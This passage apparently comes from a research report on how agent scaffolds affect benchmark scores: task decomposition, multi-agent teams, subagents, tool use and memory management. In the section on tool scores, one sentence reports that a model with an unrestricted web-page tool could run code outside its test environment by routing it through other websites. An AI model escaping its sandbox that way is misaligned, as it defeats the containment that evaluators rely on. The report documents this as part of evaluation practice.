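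The advantage of the full scaffold over direct repair is less certain. It solved 18 tasks instead of 12, but made 20 times as many model calls and cost about seven times as much, $132.69 compared with $18.85. Direct repair might have solved more tasks with that budget. The task set may also favour decomposition, because it excludes every task that a plain attempt could solve. Tan's main results include no score for best of $n$, so unlike Verma's experiment, they can't separate the value of the error messages in direct repair from the value of the extra attempts.

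#### Where decomposition did not help

Some attempts failed before the scaffold could split a proof into subgoals. In a task about removing items from a list, the full scaffold produced a file with an unfinished program and a syntax error in the specification. Lean couldn't read the file, so the part of the scaffold that divides proofs had no valid theorem to work on.

Tan also tested 30 proofs from Dalek-Bench, a new benchmark based on a cryptography library. Direct repair solved 3, direct repair with additional Lean tools solved 5, and recursive decomposition solved 2. The recursive decomposition run had not finished, so its final score might be higher. Tan reports that the scaffold often used its budget on splits that produced no proof it could repair.

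These tasks already include helper claims that the model has to prove before the main theorem, so part of the splitting is already done. This helps little if the model can't prove them. In the formula for attempts per step, $p$ is then close to zero for at least one step, and a few more attempts barely change the result. An exact checker stops the scaffold from accepting a false proof, but it can't supply a proof the model can't find.

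### Dividing work among several agents

A scaffold can also assign subgoals to separate agents. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using eight or nine models on each. In the *independent* design, three agents work alone and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them. In the *centralized* design, a coordinator divides the task among three agents, checks their work and combines it. In the *decentralized* design, three agents debate their answers. The *hybrid* design is a centralized team whose workers also message each other.

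The independent and centralized designs are the most useful to compare because both add agents, but only the centralized design divides the labour among them. The table shows average scores in per cent, with the relative change from the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark and task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 (+57%) | 63.1 (+80.8%) |
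| WorkBench: office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 (−11%) | 62.1 (−1.2%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8 | about 21 (−35%) | 31.9 (+0.2%) |
| PlanCraft: making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 (−70.0%) | 28.2 (−50.3%) |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 (−14.9%) | 50.6 (−3.1%) |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (+1.7%) | 27.8 (−19.2%) |

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and Minecraft to how well the tasks divide. In one financial task, the coordinator gave regulation and news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. None had to wait for the others. To build a wall in one Minecraft task, a single agent had to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the object. A team of agents assigned one member to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already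 see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up computation.

But the division of labour explains only part of the gain in finance. Independent agents gained about 20 points without a coordinator or checks on one another. The centralized team gained 28, so dividing and checking the work added at most about 8 points to what three separate attempts achieved. Joining three outputs may also have helped, because a longer answer can meet more of the experts' grading criteria.

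#### Software and command-line tasks

The last two rows are relevant to the claim that feedback-rich tasks benefit most from scaffolding, because both benchmarks let an agent run commands and see the errors. Neither shows a gain close to the one in finance. All four teams scored below the single agent on software repair, with losses from 2.1% for the hybrid team to 14.9% for the independent agents. On command-line tasks, independent agents gained 0.6 percentage points, while the centralized team lost 6.6.

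Each of these two comparisons uses only 20 tasks, so the score of a single model with a single design is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty, but they all attempted the same 20 tasks. The experiment therefore can't establish that a coordinator lowers software repair scores by 1.6 points, though it does make a gain as large as the one in finance unlikely.

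The experiment also does not rule out a benefit from subgoals in software. A single agent can already edit one file, run the tests and move on to the next, so the baseline included some checking between steps. The experiment measures the value of dividing the work among agents, which adds communication overhead. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams add little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. That could explain the result for software repair, but not the centralized team's loss on command-line tasks, where the single agent solved only 34.4%.

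#### Unequal budgets and amplified errors

The budgets also appear less equal than the description of the experiment suggests. The single agent could take at most 10 turns, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. Hybrid teams averaged 44.3 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The single agent succeeded about as often as the hybrid team (46.6% and 45.2%) but had about five times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the hybrid team must have used about five times as many tokens. The extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain in finance, and it makes their failure to improve software repair more striking.

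Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. This sounds like direct support for checking at each step, but the figures do not count wrong answers. They are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination. A simpler measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

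$$A = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks solved. Across all six benchmarks, single agents solved 46.6% of tasks and independent agents solved 37.0%, so $A$ is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18. Even a team that failed every task would have an $A$ of only 1.87. Centralized teams solved 46.3%, so their $A$ is about 1.01.

The figure of 17.2 is also hard to interpret because independent agents exchange no messages. The same study reports no coordination failures among them when it classifies errors by type, and error amplification has no significant overall effect on success in its statistical model. The lower failure rate of centralized teams is still consistent with a benefit from checking, but the difference is 9 percentage points, not a fourfold reduction in errors.

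### Subagents with different jobs

A scaffold can also keep one agent in charge and let it call *subagents* for particular jobs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to learn how it behaves. Hu and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, and added one component at a time.

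The experiments used two sets of subagents. The general set follows the usual stages of software development: analysing requirements, designing the architecture, writing code, writing tests and repairing defects. In the task-specific set, one subagent studies the behaviour of the original program, one compares the original with the new version, and one reviews the work before submission. In both sets, each subagent starts with an empty history, works on the same files as the main agent and returns a report.

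Without any added component, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table gives the change from these scores in percentage points and the change in the number of input tokens, with Qwen3.7-Max before the semicolon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro after it.

| Added component | Change in score | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91; +4.46 | +7%; −10% |
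| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57; +3.54 | +8%; +19% |
| Planning list | Small gains | +21%; +4% |
| General subagents | Losses | +10%; +52% |
| Compressed history | −4.86; −3.85 | −54%; −77% |
| All components, including written guides | +7.37; +6.21 | +16%; +7% |

More computation can't explain why only the task-specific subagents helped. Compared with the minimal loop, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 50% more tokens and scored lower with general subagents, but read fewer tokens and scored higher with task-specific ones.

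Hu and colleagues suggest that general subagents add coordination overhead or produce work that doesn't match the detailed requirements. The jobs also differ in how easily an agent can check them. An agent can compare the behaviour of two versions of a program by checking that they return the same output for the same input, but the original program provides no direct test of an architecture document. If that difference matters, the useful subagents helped more by adding checks than by dividing the work. The experiment can't confirm this, because Hu and colleagues added the three task-specific subagents as a group.

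The planning list is the closest example of splitting a task without checking the parts. The agent writes up to ten items, marks at most one as in progress and gets a reminder if it neglects the list, but nothing tests whether a finished item is correct. The small gains are consistent with the 20-step example, in which splitting the task without checks changes nothing, though a list may still keep an agent from forgetting a step.

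Two tasks illustrate how better checking can improve results. When rebuilding jq, a program for processing data files, the minimal agent ran the original 133 times and its version passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, the agent ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program, the minimal agent looked at the original only 3 times before it started writing and passed 62%. With the full scaffold, it looked 45 times and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, but they also found that, with Qwen3.7-Max, task-specific subagents made both very high and very low numbers of checks less common.

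These gains require someone to know in advance which jobs and checks a task needs. Hu and colleagues could design a subagent to compare two programs because every ProgramBench task supplies an original program. They tested the components only on this benchmark, so the same three subagents might add nothing to an ordinary repair, where no correct version exists yet.

Task length may also explain why subagents helped here while teams did not help on SWE-bench Verified. Rebuilding a program can require thousands of lines of code, and an early misunderstanding can affect many of them. In the repairs that Lin and colleagues examined, by contrast, the official solution usually changed a single block. Such a repair resembles the first row of the table for the shop's database, where checking each step is the same as checking the whole job.

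## Tools that supply knowledge or computation

Splitting a task into steps, making more attempts, and improving the checks don't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all. A tool can help by doing the part that the model does badly or can't do.

### Facts, calculations and the current state of the world

Suppose the shop's owner asks how many dollars she will keep from last month's 312 orders from France, after French sales tax and at today's exchange rate. The model needs the tax rate for her products, today's exchange rate and a correct sum of 312 amounts, and it could lack each for a different reason.

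The tax rate is a fact that the model may lack. A search engine can probably find it on a government website, but the model still has to detect its own uncertainty, search for the rate on this kind of product, reject a page that gives an old rate, and apply the right rate to the right orders.

The sum is a *calculation* that the model may do unreliably. Running a short program removes the arithmetic errors, but the model still has to write the program and correctly determine whether the prices already include tax. If it gets this wrong, the program returns a wrong total without any error message. The model can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the total with a rough estimate. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes a similar check in a prompt for maths problems, which instructs the model to compare the program's result with its existing knowledge and with anything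 it can work out independently.

The exchange rate is part of the *current state of the world*, which changes after training ends, so a larger model would not contain it either. The model has to treat the rate it learned in training as out of date, request the rate for the right day and check that the reply is recent. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes tools that return a value the model could in principle produce itself, such as the solution of an integral, from tools that return a value it cannot have stored, such as the current weather in a city.

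Some questions combine these gaps. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on recent Japanese certification exams in finance, where the right answer can depend on the law on a particular date. In one case, an agent retrieved the statutes in force on that date from a government website and answered a question it had failed without tools. The agent had to know which version of the law applied as well as what it said.

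### A limit on the gain

A simple formula limits how much a tool can help. Let $S_0$ be the score without the tool and $m$ the share of failures that are due to missing information, which here includes the result of a calculation. Let $r$ be the probability that the tool supplies this information in a form the model manages to use. The tool can then remove at most the fraction $mr$ of the failures, so

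$$S_{\text{tool}} \le S_0 + (1-S_0)\,mr$$

Suppose the model answers 40 of 100 questions about the shop's taxes correctly, and missing information causes half of the 60 failures. If a search engine supplies that information in usable form 60% of the time, $mr$ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the tool can remove at most 18 of the 60 failures, which would raise the score to 58. With a perfect search engine ($r = 1$), the score could reach at most 70.

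$r$ can fall to 0.6 even with a good search engine. If the model searches for the right thing 90% of the time, identifies a good result in 80% of those cases, and then uses it correctly in 85% of the remaining cases, $r$ is about 0.61.

The actual gain may be smaller than the limit because some failures have more than one cause. A model that lacks the tax rate and also misreads the question will still fail after it finds the rate. A tool can also mislead the model on questions the model would have answered correctly without it. If this happens on 4 of the 40 correct answers, the score in the example reaches only 54.

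Tools used together can prevent more failures than the sum of what each prevents alone. Suppose that of the 30 failures due to missing information, 12 need only a fact, 9 need only a calculation and 9 need both. A perfect search engine alone would prevent 12 failures and a perfect calculator alone would prevent 9, but together they would prevent all 30. An experiment that tests each tool separately can therefore underestimate the benefit of a scaffold that offers several.

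The product $mr$ is also the largest share of headroom that the tool can close. So if a tool closes 30% of the headroom, missing information must have played a part in at least 30% of the failures, unless the tool also helped in some other way, such as by giving the model more time to reason.

### From calculators to running code

Toolformer, the small model from the 2023 survey, already had tools for all three gaps, including a calendar for the current date. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching it to use them took about 0.1% of the computation of its original training. They also estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 13 for WebGPT, a model trained to answer factual questions with a web browser and cite its sources.

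Other researchers let the model write code to do its calculations. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, trace this approach to two methods, PAL and Program of Thoughts. In both, the model writes its reasoning for an arithmetic problem as a Python program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The model still has to set up the problem correctly, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic.

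Running code can also replace many other tools, because a program can read, search and edit files. Yang and colleagues tested whether coding agents need separate tools for these jobs. They gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.5, three different sets of tools:

- the agent's normal set, including tools for editing files
- a command line and tools for reading files, but no editing tools
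- a single tool that runs Python and command-line code

Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or solving a numerical problem step by step, and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench. It tried every task three times with each tool set. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the command line for computation and the normal set for repairs.

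| Tasks | Agent | Change in share solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in the share solved is statistically significant, and the only significant changes in cost are the savings of 24.6% and 19.9%. Codex saved money on repairs partly by putting several operations into one script. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output grew by 40%.

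The file-editing tools therefore barely changed which tasks these agents could solve, probably because the agents could make the same edits with code. The effect may depend on the model and the task. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier SWE-agent experiment, published in 2024, in which the agent solved 10.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench with specially designed tools than with a plain command line. Hu and colleagues also found gains of about 4 points from file tools when agents rebuilt whole programs.

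The experiment doesn't measure the value of computation itself, because the agents could run code with every set of tools. Lin and colleagues forbade execution and found that it made little difference, but they tested only software repairs, where an agent can often find the fault by reading the code. Forbidding execution on the 93 computation tasks would be more informative, because the model would have to carry out long calculations in text, but Yang and colleagues did not include that condition.

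*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested several models with tools for different subjects. Compared with a baseline called a "fixed readout", tools raised every model's accuracy by 23 to 56 percentage points on questions about molecules, 11 to 24 on networks of connected points and 10 to 15 on music. On questions about mathematics and tables, where models still had to combine the values the tools returned, most did worse with tools than when they reasoned without them. These results fit the view that a tool helps most when its output is close to the final answer, although the two sets use different baselines, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable.

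The model's use of the tools also depended heavily on the prompt. The mathematics accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, varied by as much as 36 points across five wordings of the instructions. $r$ therefore depends on the model and the instructions as well as the tool.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. When the grids were images, letting the model run Python improved its accuracy substantially, while raising its reasoning effort from low to medium made little difference. When the same puzzles were text, more reasoning effort helped more than Python did. Python probably helped more with images because it gave the model access to image-analysis programs, which could read the grids more accurately than the model could. In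 the text version, the model already had the contents of each grid.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish scores for the same model with and without tools, which gives a rough measure of the gain. They most commonly use Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500 difficult academic questions on which AISI also tried larger budgets. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick internet search.

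In the table, the exam scores for three Claude models and one of the maths results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The other maths result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's figures for its own model, and a web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam* lists the figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

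| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 0.30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 0.16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 0.18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
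| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| ArXivMath: research mathematics | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ArXivMath: research mathematics | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 2.6 | 0.29 |

Tools helped every model on the exam. Scores span 18.2 points without tools but only 5.0 with them. We would expect this if search supplies facts that only some models already know. But DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools its model had, so part of its larger gain could come from better tools or a less strict test.

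Anthropic gave its models web search, a tool for opening web pages, and code execution, so the published scores can't show how much of the gain came from looking up facts and how much from running calculations. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, runs with and without tools had the same cap of one million tokens, although the runs with tools may have used more of it. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens with tools.

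Search creates another problem, because the exam's answers may be online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the records for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. It also restricted the tool that opens web pages to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In internal tests, Anthropic had found that a model with an unrestricted version of this tool could run its own code outside the test environment by routing it through other websites.

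The maths gains are too small to interpret. Each model tried the 49 ArXivMath problems four times, for 196 answers per model. With tools, Opus 5 got one more answer right and Mythos 5.1 got five more, though those five closed 29% of Mythos 5.1's gap to a perfect score. A calculator can add little to these models' scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 earned full marks on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic published only scores with tools, so the gain can't be calculated.

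Search can also add little to scores on a test of knowledge. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested five leading models on questions from many academic disciplines and allowed unlimited rounds of web search. Search raised their scores by 1.50 to 5.17 points. GPT-5.4 at a medium setting rose from 48.55% to 50.33%, which closed about 3% of its headroom. Either few failures were due to missing facts (a low $m$), or the models couldn't find and use the facts they needed (a low $r$). The scores with and without search aren't enough to tell which.

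All 12 models in *JFinBench* improved when given a command line and web access, and the gap between the best open model and the best proprietary one fell from 12.4 points to 4.4. But the ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.87 between the settings with and without these tools. *JFinBench* suggests that stored knowledge helps an agent decide what to look up and how to apply it. If so, more knowledge would lower $m$, because the model has fewer gaps, and raise $r$, because it can fill them more reliably. General ability could also explain the stable ranking, since a model that reasons well tends to do better in both settings.

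The gap is narrower partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. With tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.9% and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%, so Kimi still made about 2.6 times as many errors.

### Retrieving sequences and designing plasmids

A biology test by UK AISI separates finding information from using it. AISI gave models web search and software for analysing biological data, then tested whether they could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the easier version, the model received references to the right database entries. In the harder version, it had to work out which sequences it needed and how to find them.

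Models can now retrieve sequences even from general instructions that don't name them. According to AISI, this and other uses of tools might shorten a design process from weeks to days. But the models still struggled to produce a complete design, partly because they put sequences together incorrectly.

Search works well for the part of the task where missing information is the main cause of failure. Once the model has the sequences, its remaining failures have other causes, and a better search engine won't fix them. A tool that could check a design and report what was wrong with it might fix them. AISI's results cover models released up to October 2025, so newer models may have overcome some of these difficulties.

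### Gains without rich feedback

None of this requires an error message, a verifier or a second attempt. In the agent loop, the observation $o_t$ contains the missing fact, and the model's next action can be the final answer. The agent in *JFinBench* got no signal that its earlier answer was wrong, but reading the right statute gave it what it needed to answer correctly. Tools could therefore help a lot in law, finance or medicine wherever the answers depend on published facts, even if the environment provides little feedback. This may partly explain why a task's subject predicts scaffold gains so poorly.

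Feedback can still make a tool more useful by raising $r$. If a programming agent looks up the wrong name for a function, running the program produces an error and the agent can search again. An agent that looks up an old tax rate gets no such error, and the total looks plausible. The same search engine would then be more reliable in programming than in tax work, although none of the experiments above tested this directly.

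Some gaps remain however good the tools are. A search engine can't return knowledge that nobody has published. The programmer who wrote the shop's website may have had a reason for using `None` that appears in no file, and the only way to learn it is to ask them. In the formula, $r$ is zero for failures caused by these gaps.

*Tacit skill* is knowledge that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as noticing that an experiment looks wrong before any measurement confirms it. At least some of this skill can be written down, since AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice for laboratory experiments. But someone still has to notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the advice, so trials with novices in real laboratories are a separate kind of evidence.

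Judgement is harder to supply with a tool because the relevant facts may already be available. A lawyer with every precedent on her desk still has to decide which argument to lead with. Anthropic's safety policy similarly describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons, and sets its threshold at a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of that threshold. If expertise is the barrier, a search engine would prevent few of the remaining failures. Tools that run simulations or test a design could help more, because they would also give the model feedback on its decisions.

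## Keeping a record over long tasks

An error message or a retrieved fact can improve a later step only if the model still has it. A model's only record of earlier calls is what the update function $f$ leaves in the history $h_t$. In a one-edit repair $f$ can keep everything, but over hundreds of steps it may have to remove most of what happened, because the history outgrows the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once.

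Suppose the shop's agent is moving the order records to the new database. At step 3 a test fails, and the error message shows that orders from before 2019 store dates with the day first. The agent corrects the conversion. By step 18 it has read more files and test output than its context window can hold. It is now rewriting the page where customers search for old orders, and it needs to know the date format again.

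### What each method can lose

The simplest scaffolds *truncate* the history by deleting the oldest messages. If each step adds $c$ tokens and the window holds $W$, a message lasts about $W/c$ steps, however important it is. The agent in the example loses the message about dates completely. If a test covers the search page, the agent can relearn the fact by failing that test. Otherwise, the mistake stays in the finished work.

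Other scaffolds *summarise*, which developers often call compaction. A model replaces the old messages with a shorter account, which might include "fixed the date conversion" but omit which orders use which format. Long tasks need several summaries, each based on the one before. If a fact has a chance $q$ of surviving each summary, it survives $n$ of them with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$, that is 59% after five summaries and 35% after ten. Such losses may explain why Hu and colleagues' agents scored 4 to 5 points lower on ProgramBench when their history was compressed.

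An agent can also write *notes* to a file outside the window, where they stay intact. But it has to realise at step 3 that the date format will matter later, and then open the file at step 18. Some scaffolds handle the second part by *retrieval*, searching the stored record for passages related to the current step. A search for "customer search page" could easily miss a note about date conversion. If the agent writes the fact down 90% of the time and finds it again 80% of the time, it has the fact in 72% of cases, however long the task. With these invented figures, notes do better than summaries from the fourth summary onwards.

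Saved notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly writes that all orders store the day first, the error may affect every later step, whereas truncation would eventually have deleted it. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt during a task. There, such an error could spread from a note into the skills and the prompt. Keeping everything can also cause errors, since the text of a failed call made Gumaan's small models more likely to repeat it.

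### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

The clearest measurement on a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize. The games have no instructions, so players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels usually extend the rules of earlier ones. Players see a new picture of the board after every action, but they never get an explanation of their mistakes. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it uses compared with human players.

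On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scaffolds differ in what the model keeps between moves. The standard scaffold, which works the same way for every company's models, provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, which summarises long conversations and preserves the model's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't read. ARC Prize doesn't enable extra tools such as code execution by default, so the adapter's advantage probably doesn't come from tools.

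The two published scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at equal settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
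| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, the adapter closed 96% of the headroom and cost a third less, so extra spending can't explain its advantage, as it could for many of the gains in earlier sections. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the adapter's column may be chance, but differences of 36 to 81 points are far too large to be chance.

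The bottom row is the most puzzling. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve, yet it still added 61.5 points. Summarising, or some other difference in how the scaffolds present the history, would have to explain most of that gain. The standard scaffold also scored lower at low effort than at none. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the standard scaffold keeps. ARC Prize did not test either explanation.

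#### The two settings in July

OpenAI had already run a similar comparison with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the standard scaffold as it worked in July. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model saw its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which takes at least 4,096 characters as text, so the model could see at most the last 42 pictures.

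Keeping the reasoning, and summarising instead of truncating, raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the interface that provides both settings. ARC Prize doesn't mention truncation in its description of the September scaffold, so the limit of 42 pictures may not have applied to Astra.

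People reasonably disagree about which scaffold is the right baseline. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the 36 points may only recover what the models lose in an unfamiliar scaffold, as with the fine-tuned models in *DCAS*. ARC Prize replied in July that fair comparisons require an approach without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which are necessary because many readers took the adapter score as evidence of progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

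### Scores when every observation is on file

If lost information were the only problem, agents with a complete record and the same model should do about equally well. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) provides a test. Its agent ran OpenAI's Codex on the 25 public games. A small program saved the description of the environment, every action and every observation to files that the agent could reread at any time. The agent also had a workspace where it could write scripts, build an index or reorganise copies of the observations.

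Rodionov compared four versions of the scaffold. The *baseline* told the agent to continue until it had finished. *Stop-and-report* changed only that instruction, telling the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A script answered each report with only a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description if necessary. A third version added *scripted resets*, in which the script restarted a level after the agent lost, instead of leaving the decision to the agent. The *specialised* scaffold, from an earlier study, also managed resets, sorted the observations by level and attempt, and required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked.

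The table shows the average scores in per cent, with a measure of token cost in millions in brackets.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted resets | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
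| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The specialised scaffold supplied no extra rules or solutions, yet it beat the baseline by 8 to 26 points. The scripted resets are the most precise evidence that an agent can have information without using it. The description given to every agent already included the rule to avoid resetting a level unless the agent had lost. Moving that rule into a script still closed 34% to 60% of the gap between stop-and-report and the specialised scaffold.

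The evidence for stop-and-report is weaker. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, its 1.9-point advantage depends on one of three runs, which scored 58.5% while the other two scored about 49%. On Terminal-Bench, its effect ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 2.3-point gain.

Rodionov offers two explanations for the gains and doesn't claim to separate them. The scaffolds may help the agent return to neglected information and follow a useful procedure more reliably. They may also make it reason more, or at better moments. Token cost increased with the score in every row, and for GPT-5.5 at high effort, it was nearly seven times as high with the specialised scaffold as with the baseline. Some of the increase could be because an agent that reaches more levels has more to play.

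GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard scaffold, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 89.6% in Rodionov's baseline. The final 51-point increase can't be attributed to the saved files alone, because Rodionov's agent could also run Python, inspect the boards as images and read a general description of the controls.

#### Tutorials

Rodionov also tested whether a longer record of relevant experience helps. In AGI Maze, an agent has to find a key and a treasure and leave a maze whose inner walls it can't see. The agent either started on the target maze or first played seven tutorials with open maps in the same session. The score again rewards solving the maze in few moves.

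| Model and reasoning effort | Effect of tutorials on the baseline | Effect on stop-and-report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | −4.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | −5.0 | −8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | −1.3 | +1.4 |

Tutorials lowered all four of GPT-5.5's scores and raised three of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Runs with tutorials used between 1.5 and 3.6 times as many tokens, counting the tutorials. Rodionov concludes that extra experience does not automatically help, but his experiment doesn't identify why it hurt GPT-5.5. The model may have struggled to find what mattered in a longer history. It may also have learned to plan from a complete map, which works poorly in a maze with hidden walls. Replacing the seven played tutorials with a one-page list of the maze's rules would help distinguish these explanations, because the agent would get the same rules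 without the long history or the practice with complete maps.

### A condition for using feedback, or a separate mechanism

Record keeping could help only because it preserves feedback. If so, the other mechanisms would depend on it, and it would add nothing where the environment gives no useful response. Alternatively, it could help even without feedback, for instance by saving the model from repeating its reasoning.

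An experiment could separate the two by varying the record and the feedback independently. To withhold feedback, the scaffold would replace each error message with a neutral acknowledgement, as Gumaan did. The following success rates are invented:

| | Feedback withheld | Feedback given |
|---|---|---|
| Record lost | 20% | 25% |
| Record kept, if it only preserves feedback | 20% | 45% |
| Record kept, if it helps by itself | 40% | 45% |

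The right-hand column is the same under both hypotheses, so an experiment that always gives feedback can't distinguish them. The experiment has to remove the feedback and test whether keeping a record still helps. ARC-AGI-3 is unsuitable because nobody can play a game without seeing the board. A long programming job would work, as would searching 3,000 pages of contracts for contradictory clauses, where the environment never indicates whether the agent is right.

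None of the studies above included such an experiment, but some of their results are relevant. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action once it no longer had to work out the game from the beginning. The scaffold was partly preserving the model's own reasoning, which isn't feedback, and an agent reading contracts would benefit in the same way. A record can also help a model that never received the feedback in it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals written by an agent running GPT-5.6. But those manuals covered the same games, so they may have worked more like a search engine that returns the answer.

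Record keeping therefore probably does more than make feedback usable, though on long interactive tasks that may still be its main role. Its value also depends on task length. On Verma's short exercises, small models did better without a record of their failures.

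## How the model's ability changes the gain

The same scaffold can help one model far more than another. In the CAIS tests, the nano version of GPT-5.4 gained far more from Codex than the full model did on the same tasks. Some of the differences between domains may therefore reflect how good models already are in each domain rather than how much feedback the domain provides.

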